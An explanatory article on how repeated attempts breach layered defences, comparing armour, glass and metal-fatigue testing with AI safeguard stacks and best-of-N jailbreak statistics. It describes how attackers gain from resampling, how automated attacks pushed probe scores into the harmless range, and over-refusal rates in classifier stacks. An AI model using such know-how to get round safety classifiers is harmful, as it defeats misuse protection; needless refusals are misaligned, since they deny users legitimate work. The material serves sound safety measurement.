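# Single-attempt and repeated-attempt reliability of layered defences

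## What it means for a barrier to resist one attempt or many

If a barrier stops 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of breaching it at least once. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so the probability that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, which leaves 0.63 for at least one breach. The same arithmetic applies to a lock, a pane of armoured glass or the software filters that AI companies put around their chatbots, as long as the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. Attempts are often not independent, and this causes much of the difficulty in testing barriers.

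An *attempt* is one strike on a physical barrier, or one submission to an AI system, that either gets through or does not. A *goal* is what the attacker wants, such as one prohibited answer from a chatbot, and an attacker may make many attempts at one goal. The *attempt budget* is the number of attempts, or the amount of time or money, that a test allows per goal. A *layer* is one protective component that can stop an attempt by itself, and a *stack* is several layers arranged so that an attempt succeeds only if it gets through every layer. A layer's *threshold* is the level of force, or the score, that separates what it stops from what it lets through. Its *miss rate* is the share of harmful attempts it lets through, which is 1% in the example above.

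A miss rate depends on the set of attempts used to measure it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on an in-house set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The miss rate on those prompts is therefore 8.5%, but it would be different on easier or harder ones.

Tests often conflate how often a single attempt succeeds with how often a determined attacker succeeds. Suppose a tester picks 100 goals, makes 100 attempts at each, and succeeds on 100 of the 10,000 attempts, so the barrier's miss rate is 1%. If every attempt had the same independent 1% chance of success, the tester would be expected to reach about 63 of the 100 goals. But the miss rate would also be 1% if the barrier failed on every attempt at one goal and stopped every attempt at the other 99, and the tester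 would then have reached only one goal.

Papers on AI security use separate measures for one attempt and for many. The single-attempt success rate, or ASR@1, is the share of goals an attacker reaches with one attempt each. The success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share reached at least once within N attempts each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model's release, reports figures of both kinds. For prompt injection, where someone plants hostile instructions in material that the AI system will read, it gives an average per query. For jailbreaks by an attacker who adjusts his approach over several turns, it counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attacks only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

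### Three ways that repetition works

In the simplest case, each attempt is a fresh random draw. The chance of rolling a six with a die is one in six on every roll, but the chance of at least one six in ten rolls is 84%.

Repeated attempts can also damage a barrier. A paper clip survives one bend and probably the next few, but each bend weakens the metal until one no harder than the first snaps it. A tester who used a new paper clip for every bend would never discover this.

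An attacker may also learn from failed attempts. Someone with ten similar keys who sets aside each key that fails will open the door by the tenth try at the latest. With the same lock, someone who forgets which keys he has tried and picks at random from all ten each time has only a 65% chance of opening it within ten tries.

Repeated attempts do not wear out an AI filter, because a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, ordinarily stay the same from one request to the next. The nearest equivalent to wear is perhaps a long conversation, where earlier turns remain in the text the model works from and may shift its later answers. An attacker can still benefit from random variation between attempts and from learning from earlier ones, and can combine the two. Repetition can also help the defender, as when a phone locks after several wrong codes.

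### Defence in depth

Since no single barrier is perfect, engineers put several in a row, a practice called defence in depth. The usual model of it, from the psychologist James Reason, treats each layer as a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are the conditions in which that layer fails, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the benefit with numbers. One safety technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk, while ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, however, the risk is 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Real stacks presumably fall between these extremes, depending on how far their layers suffer from *correlated failure*, the tendency to miss the same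 cases. Reason's model also describes accidents, in which nobody is looking for the holes, whereas an attacker searches for them.

### The layers around an AI model

The innermost layer of a current AI system is the model itself, which developers train to decline certain requests by writing a refusal instead of an answer. Many published tests cover only this layer. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra system card without its production safeguards, and says that the tests measure "one layer of robustness in our safety stack". A successful attack in such a test therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack would work on the product customers use.

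The next layer is an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores how likely a request is to be harmful. This layer acts first in time, since it can block a request before the main model starts writing. An output classifier then scores the answer, often while the main model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway through.

Anthropic's first published system used one classifier for requests and one for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless without it. This increased the compute needed to run the safeguards by about 50%. To reduce that, the paper introduced a cascade in which a classifier that uses less compute screens all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to a more accurate one. Only the more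 accurate classifier can refuse.

A cascade differs from a stack of two layers because an attack gets through if either classifier misses it. The first classifier uses less computing, and any exchange it passes never reaches the more accurate second one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of their test attacks. The resulting false alarms are tolerable because they add some computing but no refusals.

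The outermost layer works on accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that staff investigate patterns of violations and may warn a user or, in severe cases, close the account. For some kinds of misuse, the company also uses software to summarise individual interactions and search the summaries for behaviour that looks suspicious only in aggregate. OpenAI likewise lists offline threat detection and disruption after trained refusals and classifiers, and its model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Such monitoring is a layer only in a loose sense, because when it works after the fact, it can stop later attempts but not the one that exposed the attacker. It may therefore be worth nothing against a single attempt but matter more than all the other layers against a thousand.

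Experimental stacks can be longer. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, built seven layers around small open models, including a filter for improbable text, two probes that read the models' internal activity, and a component that submits several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is

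p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is its score, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice more or less adventurous. The software then usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible next steps, the least likely of which is to deny the customer's request. At a temperature of 1 the system picks that step about 2% of the time, at 0.5 about 0.1%, and at 2 about 8%. The scores are the same throughout. Once the software has drawn a token, the token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a single unusual draw near the start can send the whole answer elsewhere.

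The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and someone who controlled its starting value and everything else about the computation could reproduce an answer exactly, but users of a commercial service mostly cannot. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Computers round the intermediate results of long sums, so the order of the additions can change the last digits, and if two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can decide between them. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order of the additions. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), call the changing load on the server the primary reason hosted models are not repeatable.

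This numerical noise most affects choices the model is uncertain about. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation where the probability was close to 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A request that the model is nearly certain to refuse is therefore unlikely to get through because of rounding error alone, while a borderline request is more likely to.

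*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often models change their response to the same harmful request. It put 876 requests to four small open models, 20 times each at temperatures from 0 to 1, and used another model to sort the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew more than one kind of answer. Even with the temperature fixed at 0, the kind of answer varied across five runs for 5% to 12% of requests. At a temperature of 1, it varied for 13% to 24%.

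These are not breach rates, because a change from refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip, and some flips come from the *grader*, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For one model, Larsen traced at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature zero to the grader alone. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and large commercial ones may well be steadier. The variation between kinds of request is probably the more useful finding. Of the requests concerning copyrighted text, 89% fell below Larsen's threshold for stability (at least 16 of 20 answers of the same kind), while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Asking again seems to help an attacker a good deal with some goals and hardly at all with others, and an average over attempts hides this difference.

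Repeating a request does not give the attacker a new chance at every layer. A classifier that computes a score without sampling will give identical text almost exactly the same score each time. If the input classifier has blocked a request once, it will very likely block the same words again, so the attacker has to change them to get another chance. But the main model's answer can be different on each try, which gives the output classifier a new text to classify.

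### Where to put the cut-off

The system blocks any text that a classifier scores above a chosen cut-off. No cut-off separates harmful texts from harmless ones cleanly, because their scores overlap. For example, a student's question about toxic gases can look much like a poisoner's. A lower cut-off lets fewer harmful texts through but causes more *false refusals*, in which the system blocks harmless requests.

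Designers often set the false-refusal rate first and accept the resulting miss rate. Cunningham and colleagues tuned their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. In a later trial on live traffic, which didn't block anyone, their finished system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for its earlier classifiers.

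A false-refusal rate holds only for the kind of text it was measured on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier classifiers falsely refused 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% in a harder one. A working chemist could find the system close to unusable even if the average rate over all traffic barely changed. OpenAI similarly warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

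A probe that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts well on ordinary text can still fail under attack. Given one prompt of each kind, one of the probes that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested would score the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the prompts that their automated attack produced, because the attack had moved the scores into the range that the probe gives to harmless text.

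Adding layers makes false refusals more common, since any one layer can block a harmless request. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable layer to block just 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. They calculated from the layers' separate results on harmless test prompts that the full stack would refuse 60% of those prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran it.

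## Physical barriers: strength thresholds, wear and multiple-hit tests

Makers of armour have to measure its strength by shooting at it, whereas a classifier's designers choose its cut-off. Armour sometimes stops one bullet and lets a slower one through, so no single speed separates the shots it stops from those it doesn't. This happens because bullets of the same type differ slightly and strike at slightly different angles, and no sheet of armour is equally strong everywhere. The standards organisation ASTM (2019) calls the range of speeds where this happens the zone of mixed results.

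### The penetration curve

Engineers describe armour with a curve that gives the probability of penetration at each speed. The *ballistic limit*, or V50, is the speed at which half of the shots penetrate. Likewise, V05 is the speed at which 5% penetrate. V50 is the easiest point to measure because shots near it produce plenty of both penetrations and stops, but a wearer cares far more about the bottom of the curve.

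Suppose a type of panel has a V50 of 500 m/s, and the speed needed to penetrate it varies from shot to shot, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 m/s. A bullet at 460 m/s is two standard deviations below V50, so it penetrates only if the speed needed is at least that far below average, which has a probability of 2.3%. If someone fires six such bullets, each at a fresh panel, the chance that all six panels hold is 0.977^6, or about 87%, so the chance of at least one penetration is about 13%.

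| Bullet speed | Chance that one shot penetrates | Chance of at least one penetration in six shots at fresh panels |
|---|---|---|
| 440 m/s | 0.13% | 0.8% |
| 460 m/s | 2.3% | 13% |
| 480 m/s | 16% | 65% |
| 500 m/s | 50% | 98% |

The curve is steep, so small errors in speed matter a good deal. The US National Institute of Justice's *Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor* (2023), the current standard for American police armour, allows test shots to miss the intended speed by 9.1 m/s either way. In the example, a shot within that tolerance of 460 m/s could have anything from a 0.7% to a 6.1% chance of penetrating. Because the chance of penetration only rises with speed, the standard also counts a shot that was too slow if the bullet penetrated, and one that was too fast if the armour stopped it without too deep a dent.

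To find the curve, the institute has laboratories adjust the speed as they go. The first shot is at the *reference velocity*, the speed at which the armour is supposed to stop that bullet. If the armour stops it, the next shot is 100 feet per second (30 m/s) faster, and if not, it is that much slower. The steps shrink to 75 feet per second after the first change of direction and to 50 after the second, so most of the shots end up near V50. For soft vests, the laboratory carries on until it has at least 60 stops and 30 penetrations. It then usually fits a logistic curve,

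p(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁v))),

where p(v) is the probability of penetration at speed v, and b₀ and b₁ are the two numbers that make the curve fit the shots best. V50 is then −b₀/b₁, and V05 lies 2.94/b₁ below it. The armour passes this part of the test if the fitted probability at the reference velocity is below 5%.

In addition to the 5% limit, the institute requires a second test, in which laboratories fire many shots at about the reference velocity and a single valid penetration fails the armour. The 5% limit alone would allow a 26% chance of at least one penetration in six independent shots.

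The fitted curve is much less reliable far below V50. A normal curve and a logistic curve with the same V50 and standard deviation as in the example give similar probabilities of penetration at 460 m/s, 2.3% and 2.6%. At 420 m/s they give about 0.003% and 0.07%, a difference of more than 20 times. Ninety shots fired mostly near V50 could hardly show which curve was right. The institute allows laboratories to use another curve if they can show that it fits better, and it warns that estimates from small sets of shots are unreliable. Its minimum for the highest class of rifle plate is six stops and three penetrations, which seems very few for locating a 5% point.

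### Damage from earlier hits

The 13% in the example depends on a fresh panel for every shot. Someone under fire has only one vest.

A ceramic armour plate has a very hard outer face, which blunts or shatters the bullet, and a tougher backing of metal or fibre composite, which catches the pieces. Ceramic is very strong under compression but weak under tension, and a hit causes both, so cracks spread well beyond the point of impact. If a second bullet lands in the cracked area, the loosened ceramic breaks it up less effectively, and the backing has to stop a faster and more intact bullet. The other end of the plate may still protect almost as well as it did when new.

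Suppose that in the earlier example a first hit lowers V50 around the point of impact from 500 to 480 m/s. The chance that a second shot at the same spot penetrates at 460 m/s then rises from 2.3% to 16%. The chance of at least one penetration in two shots is nearly 18% at the same spot, compared with 4.5% on fresh panels. The 480 m/s is invented, and a real plate's V50 could fall by much more or less. In general, the chance of surviving a series of hits is the product of the chances of surviving each hit given the damage so far, and those chances tend to fall as damage accumulates.

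One remedy is to build the plate from many small tiles, so that a crack stops at the edge of its tile, but the joints between tiles are weak points. *Bullet resistant plate materials* (2021), a guideline from VPAM, a European association of test laboratories, requires seven shots for tiled plates instead of the usual three. Two of the extra shots hit joints and two hit the points where joints meet.

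Soft vests tolerate repeated hits better, but a bullet still stretches the fibres and bunches up the layers. Under ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Resistance to Penetration and Backface Deformation* (2023), the tester smooths out wrinkles by hand after each shot. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a wearer under fire will not smooth the vest between shots, so the test may slightly overstate the protection it gives in real use.

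The *explosive reactive armour* used on tanks is an extreme example of a barrier that repeated hits weaken. It consists of a layer of explosive between two metal plates and is most useful against *shaped charges*, weapons that drive a thin, very fast jet of metal into the target. When the jet sets off the explosive, the plates fly apart and keep pushing fresh metal into its path. This uses up that section of the armour, so a second hit in the same place meets only what lies underneath. Weapon designers exploit this with tandem warheads, which carry a small charge to set off the reactive armour and a larger one to follow it.

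Non-explosive reactive armour replaces the explosive with an inert material such as rubber. The jet's energy makes the metal plates bulge into its path, though less forcefully than an explosive would drive them. This armour protects less than an explosive section of similar size, but much of it remains after a hit, so it can take several. The explosive type would do better in a single-shot test, but several shots at the same place could reverse the ranking.

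### Metal fatigue

Each hit on armour is strong enough that it might penetrate, but metal can also break under repeated loads that would never break it in one go, as a paper clip does when bent back and forth. Engineers call this *fatigue*. A tiny crack starts, usually at a scratch or flaw on the surface, and grows slightly each time the metal is loaded and unloaded. As the crack grows, less intact metal is left to carry the load, and eventually it snaps.

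To measure fatigue, engineers repeatedly load identical samples at different levels of stress (force per unit of area) and count the cycles until each one breaks. They plot the results as a *stress-life curve*. Much of the curve roughly follows N = C·S^(−m), where S is the stress, N is the number of cycles to failure, and C and m are constants for the material. Since m is often 5 or more, cutting the stress by 20% can triple the life. Samples that look identical can differ in life by several times, so the curve usually shows a typical life rather than a guaranteed one.

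For many steels, the curve becomes nearly flat at around one to ten million cycles. The stress at this level is the *endurance limit*, and below it the steel seems to survive any number of cycles, at least in clean laboratory conditions. Corrosion can remove the limit. Aluminium alloys generally have no endurance limit, so even small repeated loads will eventually break them.

Real parts rarely carry the same load all the time. The usual way to add up different loads is *Miner's rule*, after the engineer Milton Miner, who published it in 1945. If a part would last N_i cycles at load level i and has had n_i cycles at that level, the rule treats it as having used up the fraction n_i/N_i of its life. It predicts failure when the fractions add up to 1:

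n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + … = 1.

Suppose a bracket lasts 100,000 cycles under a heavy load and 1,000,000 under a light one. After 40,000 heavy cycles it has used 0.4 of its life. It should then survive 600,000 light cycles, because 40,000/100,000 + 600,000/1,000,000 = 1. The rule gives the same answer if the light cycles come first.

That is its best-known weakness, because the order does matter. Under light loads, much of a part's life passes before a crack has properly started. Heavy loads that come first start a crack, which light loads can then extend. The bracket might then break after 300,000 light cycles instead of 600,000, at a sum of 0.7. If the light loads come first, it will often last beyond a sum of 1. In a part that is already cracked, one very heavy load can have the opposite effect, because it can squeeze the metal at the crack's tip and slow the crack's growth for a while.

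The rule also wrongly treats all loads below the endurance limit as harmless, because it assigns them an infinite N. These loads may cause damage once heavier ones have started a crack. Engineers still use the rule because it is simple and needs only the stress-life curve, and they often design for a sum well below 1 to allow for its errors.

### Hits per panel in armour standards

A panel can be weaker after each hit, so a test result means little unless the tester fixes how many shots each panel takes and where they land. *Standardization of Hard Body Armor Testing* (2010), from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), quotes the Defense Department inspector general's recommendation that the department's armour tests fix at least the sample size, shot pattern, types of testing and acceptance criteria.

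The National Institute of Justice requires seven shots at each soft panel of a police vest, though the ASTM method it refers to applies the neckline shot only to front panels. Shots must be at least 51 mm apart unless a standard specifies otherwise, and three must fall within a circle 100 mm across to test whether the panel can withstand a tight group. The institute also requires laboratories to wear the armour down before shooting it, by tumbling some soft panels and soaking others in water. Laboratories handle rifle plates roughly and, for the test at the reference velocity, then soak them. About 37% of the models that suppliers submit fail certification.

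The rules also allow for damage from faulty test shots. If a bullet hits a panel faster than intended and a later, valid shot penetrates, the laboratory discards the result and starts again on a spare, presumably because the faster bullet may have weakened the panel more than one at the intended speed would have.

Suppliers of rifle plates can choose three or six shots per plate in the two lower classes, RF1 and RF2, and one, two, three or six in the highest, RF3. The number of plates changes to match. An RF3 supplier can submit 36 plates for one shot each or 6 plates for six shots each, and the test at the reference velocity has 36 shots either way. The institute notes that submitting fewer plates is riskier for the supplier because each plate has to survive more hits. The choice also means that two designs can have the same RF3 rating even though one had to stop only one bullet per plate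 and the other had to stop six. Anyone who expects to be hit more than once would need to know how many shots each plate took in the test.

The supplier's choice also affects the penetration curve, which describes fresh plates if each takes one shot, but a mix of fresh and damaged plates if each takes six. The National Institute of Justice's *NIJ Standard 0101.07, Ballistic Resistance of Body Armor Addendum 2* (2025) now fixes the order of shots. The first six-shot plate is hit at positions 1 to 6 in turn, the second starts at position 2 and ends at position 1, and so on, so that each position is hit first on one plate and last on another. Without a rotation like this, a laboratory could mistake the effect of earlier damage for a weak corner.

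European practice tests close hits separately from ordinary ones. In the standard test for flat armour materials, VPAM requires three shots at each panel in a triangle with sides of about 120 mm. At that spacing, the hits will often interfere little with each other, though this depends on the material. An optional multi-hit test puts the three shots only about four calibres apart, or roughly 32 mm for a 7.62 mm rifle bullet. A material that passes has MH after its class, so a buyer can see from the rating which test it passed. VPAM covers vests separately in *Ballistic Protective Vests* (2009), which was still awaiting revision when the association updated its general rules in March 2021.

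In its ordinary test, VPAM fires a total of nine shots at three panels of a material. If each shot had an independent 5% chance of penetrating, the material would still pass this test 63% of the time and the 36-shot RF3 test 16% of the time. VPAM's *General Basics of Ballistic Material, Design and Product Tests* (2021) describes the tests as snapshots of limited scope that cannot demonstrate 100% protection.

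### Glass rated by the number of blows

Security glass is usually a sandwich of glass and plastic, and the plastic goes on holding the pane together after the glass has broken. Under the European standard EN 356, its purpose is to delay an intruder for a short time, according to BSI's *Glass in building. Security glazing* (2000), from the British standards body. With enough blows, anyone can get through. The classes, as the glassmaker Saint-Gobain (2017) lists them, are these:

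| Class | Test | Drop height | Number of blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1A | Steel ball | 1.5 m | 3 |
| P2A | Steel ball | 3 m | 3 |
| P3A | Steel ball | 6 m | 3 |
| P4A | Steel ball | 9 m | 3 |
| P5A | Steel ball | 9 m | 9 |
| P6B | Axe | – | 30 to 50 |
| P7B | Axe | – | 51 to 70 |
| P8B | Axe | – | More than 70 |

*Classification of glass commonly known as anti intrusion*, by the test institute Tecnalia, describes a test in which a 4.11 kg ball is dropped on a pane, which passes if the ball does not go through. Classes P1A to P4A all use three drops, but the height rises from 1.5 to 9 metres, which gives each impact about six times as much energy. P5A keeps the 9-metre height and raises the number of drops to nine. A pane can therefore pass P4A and fail P5A even though no single impact is harder. An international standard, ISO (2020), uses the same five ball-drop classes.

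The axe test counts the blows needed to breach a pane instead of requiring it to survive a fixed number. The tester first breaks the glass with a hammer, which takes at least twelve strikes according to Glassonweb's *Review of Security Glazing Standards and Testing*, and then cuts through the pane with an axe until there is an opening 400 mm square. The total number of strikes decides the class, according to Tecnalia. This seems the fairest way to rate a barrier that will certainly fail eventually, because it measures how much effort that takes. It works only because the pane fails within a practical number of blows. If the tester stopped after 20 strikes without completing the opening, the result would show only that the pane needs more than 20.

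### Which lessons apply to software filters

Repeated attempts do not wear out a filter, so if it keeps no record of earlier conversations, each new one is like a shot at a fresh panel. There is no accumulated damage to add up with Miner's rule, and the 13% calculation above would suit such a filter better than it suits a vest, provided that the attempts are independent.

The filter still has something like a penetration curve. Stronger attacks get through more often than weak ones, and an attack of middling strength may succeed on some tries and fail on others because the main model samples its answers. But nobody can measure an attack's strength the way armour testers measure a bullet's speed. A faster bullet of the same type is at least as likely to penetrate, so a panel stopping a shot at 480 m/s is evidence that it would also stop one at 460 m/s. An elaborate attack on a chatbot can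 fail where a plain one succeeds, so a filter that stops the elaborate attack may still let the plain one through. Armour testers have a similar difficulty when they compare different types of bullet. VPAM ranks its ammunition in ten levels but does not guarantee that armour which stops one level will stop every level below it, because bullets and materials interact in different ways.

Three attempts and nine attempts at the same filter are different tests, even if every attempt is equally strong, so a result must be reported with its attempt budget. P4A and P5A are separate classes of glass for the same reason. The endurance limit is a more misleading comparison because it can make a rare success look harmless. Steel can carry a load below that limit millions of times, since the load does practically no damage, but an attack that gets past a filter once in 100,000 tries should succeed about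 ten times in a million independent tries.

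## How the chance of a breach grows with independent attempts

When N independent attempts at a goal each have the same chance p of success, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| p | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% | Almost 100% | 7 | 29 |
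| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 | 2,995 |

At first the chance of a breach grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and it levels off as it nears 100%. The last two columns come from solving the formula for N. When p is small, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance and 3/p for a 95% chance, so making p ten times smaller means about ten times as many attempts are needed. That is a much more serious obstacle for an attacker who types each request by hand than for one whose program sends thousands.

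Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attacks, gives the example of a goal that an attacker has a 1% chance of reaching on each attempt. If the test allowed 392 attempts, the attacker would reach the goal at least once 98% of the time.

### Why the average p is not enough

The formula describes one goal, but tests cover many, and some are much harder than others. The earlier example compared two filters, A and B, each with a 1% miss rate. Filter A passes any attempt with probability 1%, while filter B passes every attempt at 1% of goals and none at the rest. After 1,000 attempts per goal, an attacker has breached A on practically all goals but B on only 1%.

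The correct way to get the success rate for a set of goals is to apply the formula to each goal and then take the average:

ASR@N = average over goals of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N,

where p_i is the chance per attempt at goal i. Applying the formula to the average p instead gives too high an answer whenever the goals differ (and N is more than 1). For example, if half the goals have a p of 2% and the other half have a p of zero, the average is 1%, but 100 attempts reach only 43% of goals instead of 63%. The easier half gains less from its higher p than the harder half loses.

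For a given average single-attempt success rate p, the success rate over N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, as with filter A, and at least p, as with filter B. If the average is 1%, the success rate over 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 63%, so the single-attempt rate alone is a very poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do.

It is equally hard to work backwards from the success rate over many attempts to the chance per attempt, p. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that harmful requests sent without any special attack wording rarely succeeded on a single try, but had a much higher reported success rate over 100 tries at the model's standard temperature. Manual inspection found at least one success in 100 attempts for about 42% of the 50 goals. If all the goals had the same p, that p would be about 0.5%. But 21 goals that succeeded every time and 29 that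 never did would also give 42%, and the average p would then be 42%. The paper notes that a best-of-100 rate is not an estimate of the chance per attempt.

### The Beta model

To predict the success rate at N attempts, a tester needs to know how p varies across goals. The *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe this variation. It covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1−p)^(β−1), and the average is α/(α+β). α mostly controls how many goals have a p close to zero. If α is below 1, the density keeps rising as p approaches zero, so many goals are very hard to reach.

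With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but few goals are close to that average. About 30% of goals have a p above 10%, and another 30% have a p below 1%, including the 12% of all goals with a p below 0.1%.

If an attacker picks one of these goals at random and keeps attacking it, the first attempt has a 9% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the goal is one of the hard ones. A standard result is that after k failures the distribution for that goal becomes Beta(α, β+k), so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α+β+k). In the example, this falls to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100. Later attempts succeed less often because the attacker has already reached most of the easy goals, but someone who looked only at those attempts might think that the filter was getting stronger.

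Multiplying the chances of failure together gives the share of goals that remain unbreached:

1 − ASR@N = β/(α+β) × (β+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (β+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

= [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When N is large, the second bracket is close to N^(−α). This gives the law that Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive:

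ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

In the example, the bracket is 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158. Their product is 0.27, so the law predicts that 100 attempts will reach about 73% of goals. The exact formula gives 74%. If every goal had a p of 9%, 100 attempts would reach almost all of them.

| Attempts per goal | Same 9% for every goal | Beta model, exact | Law for large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 33% |
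| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 73% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 89% | 89% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 96% | 96% |

The law is clearly inaccurate at ten attempts. Feng and colleagues correct for small N by replacing N with N + β + (α−1)/2, which brings the estimate back to 41%.

The hard goals matter most when estimating how many attempts an attacker needs to reach nearly every goal. With a uniform 9%, reaching 95% of goals takes 32 attempts per goal, but in the Beta example it takes about 6,600. The average number of attempts before the first success is infinite in this example, as it is whenever α is 1 or less, because a few goals take extremely long, although the median is only 18. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures safety by the number of outputs a model generates before the first unsafe one. It uses survival analysis,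 the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, because a tester may never see an unsafe output within any practical number of tries.

After N attempts, an attacker has probably reached most goals whose p is well above 1/N and few of those whose p is well below it. The unbreached share is therefore roughly the share of goals with a p below 1/N, which in a Beta distribution shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Halving the unbreached share takes twice as many attempts if α is 1, but 5.7 times as many if α is 0.4, so risk grows slowly at large N when α is small. Feng and colleagues remark in one passage that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but this contradicts their own formula.

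The preceding results apply to an attacker who wants one particular thing. An attacker who would be satisfied with any prohibited answer can choose a new goal at random for each attempt. Feng and colleagues show that variation between goals then has no effect, and the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is averaged over goals. In the example, 100 such attempts would almost certainly produce a prohibited answer, whereas 100 attempts at one randomly chosen goal have only a 74% chance of at least one success. Against this attacker, filters A and B each have a 63% chance of a breach in 100 attempts.

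### The power law of 2024

Researchers saw this slow growth in data before they had an explanation for it. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues attacked several models repeatedly and found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as a power law, a·N^(−b), where a and b depended on the model and the kind of input. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is nearly equal to the unbreached share, so there this formula agrees with the one from the Beta model, with b equal to α. Another group found the same pattern that year in models' repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

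Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that the power law was puzzling because the chance that all N attempts at a single goal fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This shrinks exponentially, and so eventually much faster than any power law. They checked the data goal by goal and found exponential decline each time. The power law appears only in the average across goals, because as N grows the remaining failures come from increasingly hard goals. They also proved, under mild conditions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of goals near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). The Beta distribution is one of several with this property.

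The attack's success rate against one model in the 2024 data, Llama 3 8B, climbed faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every test request within the permitted number of tries, so no extremely hard requests slowed the average.

Before this explanation, researchers usually forecast success over many attempts by plotting the measured rates on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identified several faults in this method. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are noisier than others. The curve may also not yet follow a power law in the range tested, in which case the line has the wrong slope. They instead fitted a Beta distribution to the number of successes on each problem.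 They also recommended making more of the attempts on the hardest problems, because these largely determine the success rate over many attempts.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Feng and colleagues tested their version of the Beta method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They attacked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models well behind the best of 2026, using three types of attack: random perturbation of the request, learned additions to it, and rewriting by a model trained for the purpose. Two automated graders judged the answers, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and grader.

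For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to find the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, tried to predict the true rate from them alone, and averaged the results of five such draws.

The simplest prediction, which can be called the plug-in method, uses each request's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with 3 successes in 100 attempts gets a p of 3%, but one with no successes gets a p of zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. That can be wrong, because a request with a true p of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts but an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000.

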